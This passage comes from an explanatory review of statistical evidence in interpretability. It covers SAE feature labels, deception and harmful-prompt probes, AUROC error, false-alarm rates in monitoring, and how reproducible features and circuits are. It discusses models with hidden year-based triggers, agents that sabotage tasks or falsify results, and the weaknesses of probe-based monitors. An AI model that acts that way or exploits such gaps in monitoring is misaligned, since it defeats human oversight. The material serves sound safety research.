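A high label score, with these controls, supports the claim that the label helps predict where the feature is active in text like the test excerpts. The usual samples are enough to support this claim for a dictionary's features on average, but not for a single feature. A claim that a feature responds to *all* text of some kind also needs a sensitivity test on new examples.

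The scores in the table at the start of this section are based only on the text that activates a feature, so they don't measure the feature's effect on the model's answers. Liu, Li and colleagues describe a feature that is active on words about cats but, when strengthened, makes the model more likely to produce words such as "cute" and "lovely". Among the features for which they had reliable descriptions of both the activating text and the promoted text, the two differed in meaning 70.7% of the time. A feature accurately labeled "deception" might therefore be active when the model reads about deception without making the model deceptive. To find out, researchers have to change the feature's activity and measure how the model's answers change.

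## How many examples does a probe's accuracy rest on?

Researchers have trained safety probes on datasets ranging from about 200 short statements to more than 150,000 rows of text. Test sets are often large enough to measure a probe's accuracy on similar text to within a few percentage points. But the examples usually share a source or a style, and a probe that scores above 98% on one collection of harmful requests can miss nearly all the requests in another.

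### Training a linear probe

At each layer of a language model, a list of $d$ numbers represents the model's activity on a token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{deceptive}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Here $x$ is the activity, $w$ is the list of weights, and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities match the labels of the training examples as closely as possible. The result is a flat boundary through a $d$-dimensional space, with "deceptive" on one side and "honest" on the other.

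Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained deception probes on about 200 statements of fact, such as one about the size of the blue whale. They fed each statement to the open model Gemma 2 9B as if the model had written it, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after one to pretend to be deceptive. Each probe used the model's internal activity to predict which instruction preceded the statement. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement was true.

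### Why a perfect fit proves nothing

That training set has about 400 examples, while each layer of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 dimensions. With more dimensions than examples, a linear probe can fit almost any set of labels.

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many of the $2^N$ ways of labelling $N$ points a linear boundary can reproduce. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) restates the result for boundaries through the origin:

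$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

The formula requires points in general position, meaning that no set of $d$ or fewer is linearly dependent. The constant $b$ has the same effect as one extra dimension.

When $N$ is at most $d$, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and the formula gives $2^N$, so a linear boundary can reproduce every possible labelling. When $N$ is $2d$, it can reproduce exactly half. For example, four points in a plane have 16 possible labellings, and a linear boundary can reproduce $2(1+3)=8$ of them.

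In high dimensions, the chance that a linear boundary can fit coin-flip labels drops abruptly as the number of points grows, as the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) shows. With 4,096 dimensions, the chance is about 98% for 8,000 points but only about 1% for 8,400. A linear boundary can always fit 1,000 training examples, so a training accuracy of 100% on that many is no evidence that the model represents anything.

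Real activity may not be in general position. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) shows that this condition can fail when data lie on a simpler structure within the space. The probe then has less freedom than Cover's formula implies. Researchers also usually penalise large weights, which limits overfitting, but neither the reduced freedom nor the penalty is a reason to trust training accuracy.

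Cover's theorem applies only to the examples a probe is fitted to. A probe fitted to coin-flip labels would get about half of a balanced held-out set right. With 100 held-out examples, it would usually score between 40% and 60%.

### Held-out data and controls

Held-out examples can still be too similar to the training examples. Suppose a researcher writes 1,000 passages from 20 templates, using ten only for honest passages and ten only for deceptive ones. If she splits the passages at random, the training and test sets will both contain every template, and a probe that only recognises templates will score 100%. Holding out four whole templates prevents this, but the 200 test passages may then provide little more information than four independent observations.

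Test information can also leak into a probe during data preparation and feature selection. For probes that use a few SAE features, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) removed test texts that also appeared in training. During cross-validation, it chose the features separately for each fold, using only that fold's training data, because choosing the most predictive features from all the data would let the test labels influence the probe.

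*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a check on how much the probe itself contributes to its accuracy. The probes identified parts of speech. A probe could do well at this by memorising that "walk" is usually a verb, without using its role in the sentence. The control task assigns each word a random part of speech, which it keeps wherever it appears. The model can't have learned these labels, so success on them comes from the probe's ability to memorise. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe that scored 97% on the real task and 92% on the control task would have a selectivity of only 5 points.

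*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control task is relatively trivial. The best strategy is to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for new words. The control therefore detects memorisation of words but may miss other shortcuts, so researchers need to design the control around the shortcut they suspect.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept the link between position and label but removed any other. All 50 probes at the main layers did better with the real labels than with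 the shuffled ones.

In a permutation test, the researcher repeats this shuffling many times, perhaps 999, retraining the probe and recording its held-out score each time. If the probe trained on the real labels beats all 999 scores, the P value is 0.001. That makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the probe may still rely on a misleading cue that correlates with the real labels. When all passages from a template share a label, they must still share one after each shuffle, or the P value will usually be too small.

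Researchers can look for misleading cues by training a simple classifier on the text alone. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with accuracies above 98%. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. When the researchers replaced the harmful content but kept the structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread", the probes still called 63% to 92% of the new prompts harmful.

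### AUROC and its standard error

Accuracy depends on the threshold at which a score counts as a detection, so many papers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This curve plots the share of deceptive examples caught against the share of honest ones wrongly flagged, at every threshold. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

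Hanley and McNeil published a common approximation to its standard error in 1982. For an AUROC of $A$, with $n_1$ deceptive and $n_0$ honest examples, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

where $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. At an AUROC of 0.95 with 50 examples of each kind, $Q_1$ is 0.905, $Q_2$ is 0.926 and the standard error is 0.023. The 95% interval runs from about 0.91 to 0.99. With 500 of each, the standard error is 0.007. The scarcer kind of example limits the precision, so ten deceptive examples and 1,000 honest ones give a standard error of 0.048.

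### Sample sizes of safety probes

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained to recognise conversations in which a model's output could lead to significant harm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests falsehood probes on agents that sabotage their tasks in a simulation.

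The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models with a hidden trigger. These models behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but harmfully when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a probe on prompts that asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous and supplied the answer "yes" or "no".

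| Property | Training data | Test data | Result, with 95% interval where calculable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | Up to 800 prompts | Up to 200 prompts | Accuracy above 98% |
| Deception | About 200 facts, each under two instructions | 10 datasets | Mean AUROC 0.69 (0.57 to 0.81) |
| High-stakes conversations | Prompts written by GPT-4o | 6,461 examples from 6 datasets | Mean AUROC above 0.91 |
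| Cyberattack requests | Short prompts and multi-turn conversations | 9 sets, one with 231 very long attacks | Selected probe missed 3.0% of the long attacks (1.5% to 6.1%) |
| Sabotage by agents | Up to 152,980 rows | Simulated agent tasks | On the largest Qwen model, caught 25 to 28 points more steps than a language-model monitor, at 1% false alarms |
| Hidden triggers | A small set of yes-or-no pairs | Prompts with and without the trigger | AUROC above 0.99 |

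The interval for deception treats the ten datasets as the sample because the claim is about deception in general. The count of 231 comes from the published error rates, nearly all of which are multiples of 1/231. By the same reasoning, the test set of harmless multi-turn conversations about security probably contains only 61 examples. The selected probe wrongly flagged 11.5% of them, with an interval from 6% to 22%.

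McKenzie and colleagues give 95% intervals over three training runs, which reflect the choice of seed but not the choice of test examples. Their datasets range from 86 to 2,984 examples. At an AUROC of 0.91, the choice of examples alone would add a margin of about ±0.06 for the smallest dataset and ±0.01 for the largest. GPT-4o labelled the examples, and the researchers discarded those it found ambiguous, so the scores apply to relatively clear cases.

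The hidden-trigger result is impressive for such a small training set, but MacDiarmid and colleagues explain that the trigger changed the model's activity so much that many directions could separate the two cases. A subtler hidden behaviour might be harder to find. Barez and colleagues point out that a successful probe shows that a model contains information, not that it uses it.

### Alarms when deception is rare

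A monitor checks ordinary traffic, where deception may be very rare. If a share $p$ of answers is deceptive, and the probe catches a share $s$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{sp}{sp+f(1-p)}$$

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, and the probe catches 95% of deceptive answers with a 1% false-alarm rate. In 100,000 answers, it catches 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and flags 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of the flagged answers are deceptive. For that share to reach half, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%.

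The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no monitor could use. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deceptive agents, a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 18.9% at 1%. That drop is surprisingly large, because ignoring half the alarms at random at the 2% threshold would also have halved the false-alarm rate and still caught at least 28%. The 1% result may be partly noise. If the sample had only 37 runs with falsification, the smallest number that fits both percentages, the 95% interval around 18.9% would be 9% to 34%.

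The false-alarm rate in that test is also per conversation turn. If false alarms were independent across turns, a 1% rate would mean at least one false alarm in 18% of honest 20-turn runs.

McKenzie and colleagues found that their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. They conclude that neither could work alone where false alarms directly affect users.

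Showing that false alarms are rare takes many honest examples. If a probe raises no false alarms on 299 honest examples, the 95% upper limit on its false alarm rate is 1%. But a useful threshold usually produces some false alarms. If the true rate is 0.5%, a tester needs about 1,900 honest examples for an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 1%. Showing that a rate is below 0.095% would take about 3,150 honest examples, even with no false alarms.

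Setting the threshold also requires a large sample. Suppose a developer sets it at the second-highest score among 100 honest examples, so only one example exceeds it. The observed false-alarm rate is 1%, but the true rate could easily be from 0.2% to 5.4%. With 10,000 honest examples and 100 above the threshold, the range would be about 0.8% to 1.2%.

These examples also need to resemble real traffic. Kramár and colleagues used ordinary user prompts, and when choosing a threshold they weighted false alarms on these prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. They also had a language model check the cases where the probe was unsure. The combination had a lower error rate than either alone, though many of the confidence intervals overlapped.

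### New kinds of text

A probe's accuracy on data similar to its training data may not hold on other data, as Wang and colleagues found with probes for harmful prompts. A perfect score on 200 test prompts has a 95% confidence interval of 98% to 100%, but that interval applies only to prompts from the same population as the test set. When they tested probes on HarmBench and AdvBench, which they had left out of training, accuracy was between 0% and 43%.

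The models could still recognise the harm when Wang and colleagues asked them directly. The three they asked classified at least 96% of the same requests correctly. Wang and colleagues blame the probing method because several types of classifier failed in the same way, but all of those classifiers were trained on narrow data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites work by Kumar in which changing only the writing style reduced the accuracy of probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance, and training on varied styles restored nearly perfect detection. This suggests that the narrow training data caused much of the failure Wang and colleagues found.

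Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 71% of the variance in AUROC, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. Adding more facts would therefore be a poor way to improve such a probe.

With the standard instructions, the AUROC ranged from 0.984 on one dataset to 0.374 on another, where the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. The instructions that did best on a small validation sample raised the mean AUROC only from 0.689 to 0.721. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations contained a usable signal, but some of it may have been specific to each dataset.

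A change in prompt length can disrupt a probe as much as a change in style. In the tests by Kramár and colleagues, a linear probe that averaged its score over every token missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. Averaging dilutes a harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Probes that used the highest-scoring stretch of text missed far fewer long attacks, even when trained without long prompts.

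McKenzie and colleagues found that adding 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting significantly improved probes trained on synthetic prompts. In *Telling FIBS*, performance was still improving at 152,980 training rows.

### Probes built on SAE features

Probes might work better on SAE features than on raw activations, because a probe that uses a few features matching human concepts should need less training data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 datasets, with up to 1,024 training examples each. The test sets had at least 100 examples each and averaged 1,945. A small difference between two probes on a 100-example test set could be noise, but the average difference over all 113 datasets is much more reliable.

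They compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression on the raw activations. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score, first with SAE probes as an option and then without them. Adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score under standard conditions and gave no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. In a direct comparison, logistic regression did better than SAE probes when some training labels were wrong.

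SAE probes often did worse on new kinds of text as well, in tests on eight datasets with 300 altered examples each. One feature that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French.

Bricken and colleagues had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, but they tested only one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the result also depends on the baseline. SAE probes that used the whole text beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of datasets when the ordinary probes used only the last token, but on only 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text.

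Later work has not overturned the main result. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports a new design that beat older ones on a standard benchmark but improved only marginally on the 113 datasets. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that a probing test based on the original work was the most reliable of the SAE measures examined, though it was poor at separating variants of the same design. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that raw activity has limits too, because when a model represents more concepts than its activity has dimensions, a linear probe can fail on new combinations of concepts that each appeared in training.

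## Do features and circuits reappear when the analysis is repeated?

Many features and circuits don't reappear when the analysis is repeated. Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same activations with different random seeds can share fewer than half of their features, and automated searches for a circuit can return mostly different connections when the analyst changes a setting. Larger samples would remove some of this disagreement, but even unlimited data would not remove all of it, because several explanations can fit the same model equally well.

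### Matching the features of two SAEs

An SAE lists its features in an arbitrary order, so feature 500 in one SAE has no special connection with feature 500 in another. Researchers compare the features' directions instead. Each feature has an encoder direction, the pattern of activity that makes it active, and a decoder direction, the pattern it adds when the SAE rebuilds the model's activity. The cosine similarity of two directions $u$ and $v$ is

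$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use the Hungarian algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other so that the average similarity is as high as possible. They run it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A feature counts as shared if it gets the same partner in both runs, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Matches this close rarely occur by chance, since in the 768 dimensions of the small model Pythia-160M, the nearest of 32,768 random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.15.

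Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order, differing only in their seed, shared 42% of their 32,768 features. On the much larger Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared 30%. Training more SAEs only slowly increased the share of features with a match. With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an average SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap was lower for SAEs with more features and higher for SAEs trained longer.

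The unmatched features often have good labels. One responded to definite articles and similar words in legal text, and its label had a detection score of 0.91. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to punctuation and short connecting words, and the two directions had a similarity of only 0.27. Paulo and Belrose used 200 excerpts per label, far more than usual, so noise probably doesn't explain the high score. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE would have missed the legal-text feature.

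Agreement across seeds also depends on the type of SAE. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, while the older ReLU SAE penalises total feature activity. ReLU SAEs agree more, but at similar sparsity they reconstruct the model's activity less accurately.

### Do the unstable features matter?

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is much higher than the figures from Paulo and Belrose, partly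 because the matching rule ignores encoder directions and the dictionaries are smaller.

The unstable features contributed little to the SAE's performance. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off some stable features, then four times as many unstable ones, which removed about 1.6 times as many activations. Switching off the stable features still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions. The unstable features also tended to have more superficial labels. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels but only 11% of the stable features' labels.

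Unstable features from different seeds occupy much the same subspace of the model's activations, and this subspace has fewer effective dimensions than the one the stable features occupy. Two SAEs can cover the same subspace without sharing any features. Suppose one SAE describes a three-dimensional space with features along the three axes, and another uses the perpendicular directions (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The highest similarity between a feature in the first set and one in the second is 0.67, so no feature counts as shared, even though both sets span the same space.

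Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but features for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

This is good evidence against the suspicion that unstable features are pure noise. It is less helpful when a safety claim rests on one feature, because finding the same subspace again doesn't identify which direction within it means "deception". The switching-off test also measures average effects, so switching off a feature that is active on one token in a million would hardly change the average prediction, however important that token was. Unstable features are already active less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%.

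More training data makes features reappear more consistently, but only up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable features fell, then levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that met the strict matching rule was 2% with 5 million tokens, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at these smaller sizes, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that features would reappear.

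Those percentages may overstate agreement between seeds. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples have the same index number in both SAEs, such as 2782 and 2782. That would almost never happen if the SAEs had started from different random values, so the runs probably shared a seed.

Changes to training can make features more reproducible. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) added a penalty on large weights, and the share of live features that met the strict rule across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also left most features dead. In one setting only 1,699 of 16,384 stayed live, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled features from many SAEs, kept those that recurred most often and briefly trained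 a new SAE starting from them. The new SAE reconstructed the model's activity about as well as an ordinary one.

### From activation patching to a circuit

Circuit researchers treat a model as a set of components joined by edges that each carry one component's output to another. They use activation patching to find which edges matter for a behaviour. An example prompt is "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Anna".

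1. Run the model on this clean prompt and record how strongly it prefers "Anna" to "Tom".
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, with the second "Tom" changed to an unrelated name so that the clue is gone, and save the internal activity.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but replace what one edge carries with its value from the corrupted run, and record the preference again.

The edge's score on prompt $x$ is the change this causes:

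$$S(e,x) = Y_{\text{patched}}(x) - Y_{\text{clean}}(x)$$

If the preference falls from 3.0 to 1.8, the score is −1.2. An edge that plays no part scores about zero. Researchers average each edge's scores over many prompts, rank the edges by the size of the average, and keep those above a cut-off. The edges they keep are the circuit. Patching every edge on every prompt takes a lot of computation, so most studies use attribution patching, which estimates the scores from the model's gradients.

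*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how much an edge's score varies from prompt to prompt. With exact patching on GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was often close to half the mean. With attribution patching, it often exceeded the mean.

Averaging over 100 prompts makes each edge's score reasonably precise, but small errors can still change which edges make the cut-off, and therefore the circuit. Suppose two edges have true average absolute scores of 1.00 and 0.95, each with a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, and only one can be included. If their errors are independent, the weaker edge is chosen 36% of the time with 100 prompts. Reducing that to 5% takes about 2,200 prompts, and a real model has thousands of candidate edges.

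### How much do circuits overlap?

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If two circuits have ten edges each and share seven, they contain 13 different edges between them, and the index is 7/13, or 0.54. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no edges.

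Méloux and colleagues studied three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B) on three tasks. The tasks were choosing the right name (as in the example above), making a verb agree with its subject, and naming a later year than the one in the prompt. They drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and repeated the whole search on each. The average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges.

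Rewording the prompts gave a higher average, 0.80. However, the researchers did not reword the verb-agreement prompts, so the two averages cover different tasks.

Changing the settings had a larger effect. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings on the Llama model trained to follow instructions and compared each circuit with the median one. The lowest overlaps were 0.071 on the names task and 0.086 on the years task. Given the circuit sizes, 0.071 means that circuits of nine and six edges shared one edge, and 0.086 means that circuits of ten and 28 edges shared three.

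The names task is a weak test of whether circuits reappear, because its circuits gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, and two circuits that both fail to reproduce a behaviour have no reason to agree. The years task is a better test, since both circuits disagreed with the model on only about 20% of prompts. Its index is low partly because the two circuits differ in size. Even if the smaller circuit had been entirely inside the larger one, the index would have been only 0.36.

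Better methods reduce some of the variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) repeated the search on four samples of 1,000 prompts per task. CEAP, a new way of estimating the scores, gave more stable circuits than a standard method, and these circuits were about as faithful to the model. The paper also found that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, so a search that pools several templates may average over different mechanisms.

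*Certified Circuits* (2026) tested a procedure that combines 1,000 random deletions and found nearly the same circuit each time, with a mean overlap of 0.973 across 40 seeds and 100 image classes. The test used image models and repeated only the random part of the procedure, but it shows that automated circuit searches can give consistent results.

A finished circuit's faithfulness score, which measures how well the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, also has sampling error. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) kept each circuit fixed and resampled its 200 test prompts twice. In the median case, the 95th percentile of the gap between the two scores was 5.6 points. With 200 prompts, a gap of a few points is therefore not enough reason to prefer one circuit to another.

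### Thousands of defensible analyses

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would reach the same conclusion. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was choosing the right name. Mahale preregistered 18,480 specifications, each a different combination of seven choices: the search method, the way of disabling edges, the kind of corrupted prompt, the metric for judging the circuit, the threshold for its size, the prompt variant and the seed. Every option came from published software or research.

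One of the seven search methods crashed, which left 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. Fixed computer code turned each of the other 7,561 circuits into a short statement of the kind a developer might file with a regulator. The statement says whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. If $n_c$ of $N$ specifications lead to statement $c$, the probability that two of them lead to different statements is

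$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The result was 73.2%, against a maximum of about 89% with nine possible statements. The most common statement, a distributed circuit in the early layers, came from 41% of the specifications. The next most common, a sparse circuit in the late layers, came from 28%. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges.

The metric made the most difference. The statements differed in 59.4% of pairs of specifications with the same metric, compared with 73.1% of pairs with the same seed, which is almost exactly the rate in the full set. The seed in this study only decides which prompts the analyst samples, so drawing new prompts added very little to the disagreement caused by the other choices.

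This doesn't mean that two analyses differing only in their seed would agree, because the pairs with the same seed still differed in other ways. It also doesn't contradict the bootstrap results from Méloux and colleagues, who compared individual edges rather than broad statements about layers.

Much of the 73% comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the statements differed 27% of the time. Statements based on random sets of edges of matching size differed 42% of the time, so the searches find something real. The 27% is an average across sizes. The rate was between 34% and 58% at every size from 10 to 2,000 edges, but circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 edges all led to the same statement.

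The specifications that produced a claim were also unevenly spread across metrics. Those using comprehensiveness produced a circuit in 3,947 of 3,960 cases, and those using sufficiency in only 877. A different mix of metrics would give a different overall rate.

The 95% interval for the 73.2% figure runs from 72.5% to 73.8%, but it covers only uncertainty within this set of choices. The study covers only one model and one task. As of August 2026, Mahale had preregistered a replication on Pythia-160M but had not yet run it.

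*CIRCUS* (2026) repeats the circuit search under many settings and sorts the edges into a core that nearly always appears, a contingent group that depends on the settings, and noise. It has been tried only on short factual prompts and models of one to two billion parameters.

### Different edges, same computation?

Two circuits can differ in their edges and still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The model sees a random sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and has to produce D. They kept the task the same but drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using three sets of prompts per condition.

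Circuits from different bands had different edges, but functional tests suggested that the models handle rare and common words by the same mechanisms. The researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found in only one condition. The added edges raised accuracy in the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as in the condition they came from. Edges that appeared in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest.

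As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small models to use two mechanisms, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from memory after another. A separate test confirmed that the two rules used different components in six of the models. The method detected the difference in all six, since the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method might still miss a subtler difference in an ordinary model.

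| What changed between searches | Study | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Random deletions, image models | *Certified Circuits* | 0.97 |
| Wording of the prompts | Méloux and colleagues | 0.80 |
| Bootstrap sample of prompts | Méloux and colleagues | 0.56 |
| New prompts from the same band | Bayat Makou and colleagues | 0.39 to 0.80, depending on the model |
| Prompts from a different band | Bayat Makou and colleagues | 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model |
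| Any of seven analytic choices | Mahale | 0.14 |

If this reading is right, Mahale's 73% might only reflect which of many equivalent circuits each search happened to return. Mahale tested that by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right. They agreed on 60% of prompts, but circuits can agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Two circuits that were each right on a random 72% of prompts would agree on about 60% of all prompts. Kappa was 0.015, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

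That conclusion is sound for the whole collection, because many of the small circuits were right only about half the time, and circuits that don't reproduce the behaviour can't be equivalent explanations of it. The conclusion is less certain for the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time. For these, a low kappa means only that their few errors fell on different prompts. Two circuits could share one main mechanism and still fail on different prompts because they lack different supporting edges.

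Bayat Makou and colleagues report that their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts in the four larger models, but that figure isn't corrected for chance. The circuits averaged 88% to 96% accuracy, so circuits with independent errors would agree on about 79% to 92% of prompts. The transfer of edges between bands is stronger evidence. They also swapped the model's internal activity between prompts from different bands, and the output followed the swapped activity at least 94% of the time in those four models.

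Both studies therefore show that edge lists vary a great deal, but they reach conflicting conclusions about what this implies. They also differ in task, model, search method and range of settings. A fairer test would use only Mahale's accurate circuits, match them for size and check whether the edges found only in one circuit can replace those found only in another. Until someone does this, different edges are weak evidence of different mechanisms. An analyst who finds a circuit that performs well also has only weak evidence that it is the only mechanism.

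### When more prompts would not help

An explanation is non-identifiable when the available measurements can't distinguish it from other explanations, even with unlimited data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A model receives an input of 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either component is 1.

A circuit containing only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one containing only B. Testing them on a million more inputs wouldn't distinguish them. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help either, since both have one component.

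A different experiment distinguishes between these circuits. If the input is 0 and A is forced to 1, the full model outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B outputs 0 because it has no working A. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both components matches the full model in both tests.

Real models can have the same problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, several circuits with little overlap can all be faithful to one task. There are so many possible sets of edges that some very different sets add up to nearly the same output. The proof doesn't establish how often a search will find such circuits.

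*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looked for alternative circuits in ordinary language models from three families by testing every subset of a chosen group of neurons. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. A researcher who studies only confident answers may therefore miss some of the model's alternative circuits.

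Méloux and colleagues point out that unstable results alone don't prove non-identifiability, because noisy scores also produce different circuits. One check is to repeat the analysis with increasingly large samples. If the disagreement comes from noise, it should keep shrinking, but if it levels off, more data of the same kind probably won't remove it.

Even then, there is another possible cause. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on a full dataset and on a random fraction of it will converge on the same features as the data grow, but only under certain conditions, including that all the best solutions contain the same features and that training reaches one of those solutions. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to training that settles into different local optima, which are solutions that no small change can improve. The plateau at 8% in the GPT-2 experiments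 could come from local optima, non-identifiability or both.

### Retraining the model

All of these studies repeat the analysis of a finished model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, instead compared nine training seeds of each of four Pythia models, looking for attention heads that focus on the previous token. (An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in the text.)

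Previous-token heads appeared at about the same point in training in every case, after roughly 1,000 steps or two billion tokens, but their position in the network varied more. The finding that models of this kind develop a previous-token head therefore held up across seeds, though a claim that a specific head in a specific layer does the job may apply to only one trained model. Trott measured where the heads attend, which is not enough to establish what the model uses them for.

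## What happens when thousands of features or many harms are tested at once?

A researcher looking for a deception feature may test every feature in a sparse autoencoder, and a developer may check a new model for 20 kinds of harm. Each test has a chance of a false positive, so a large enough search will usually produce at least one even when no real effect exists. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

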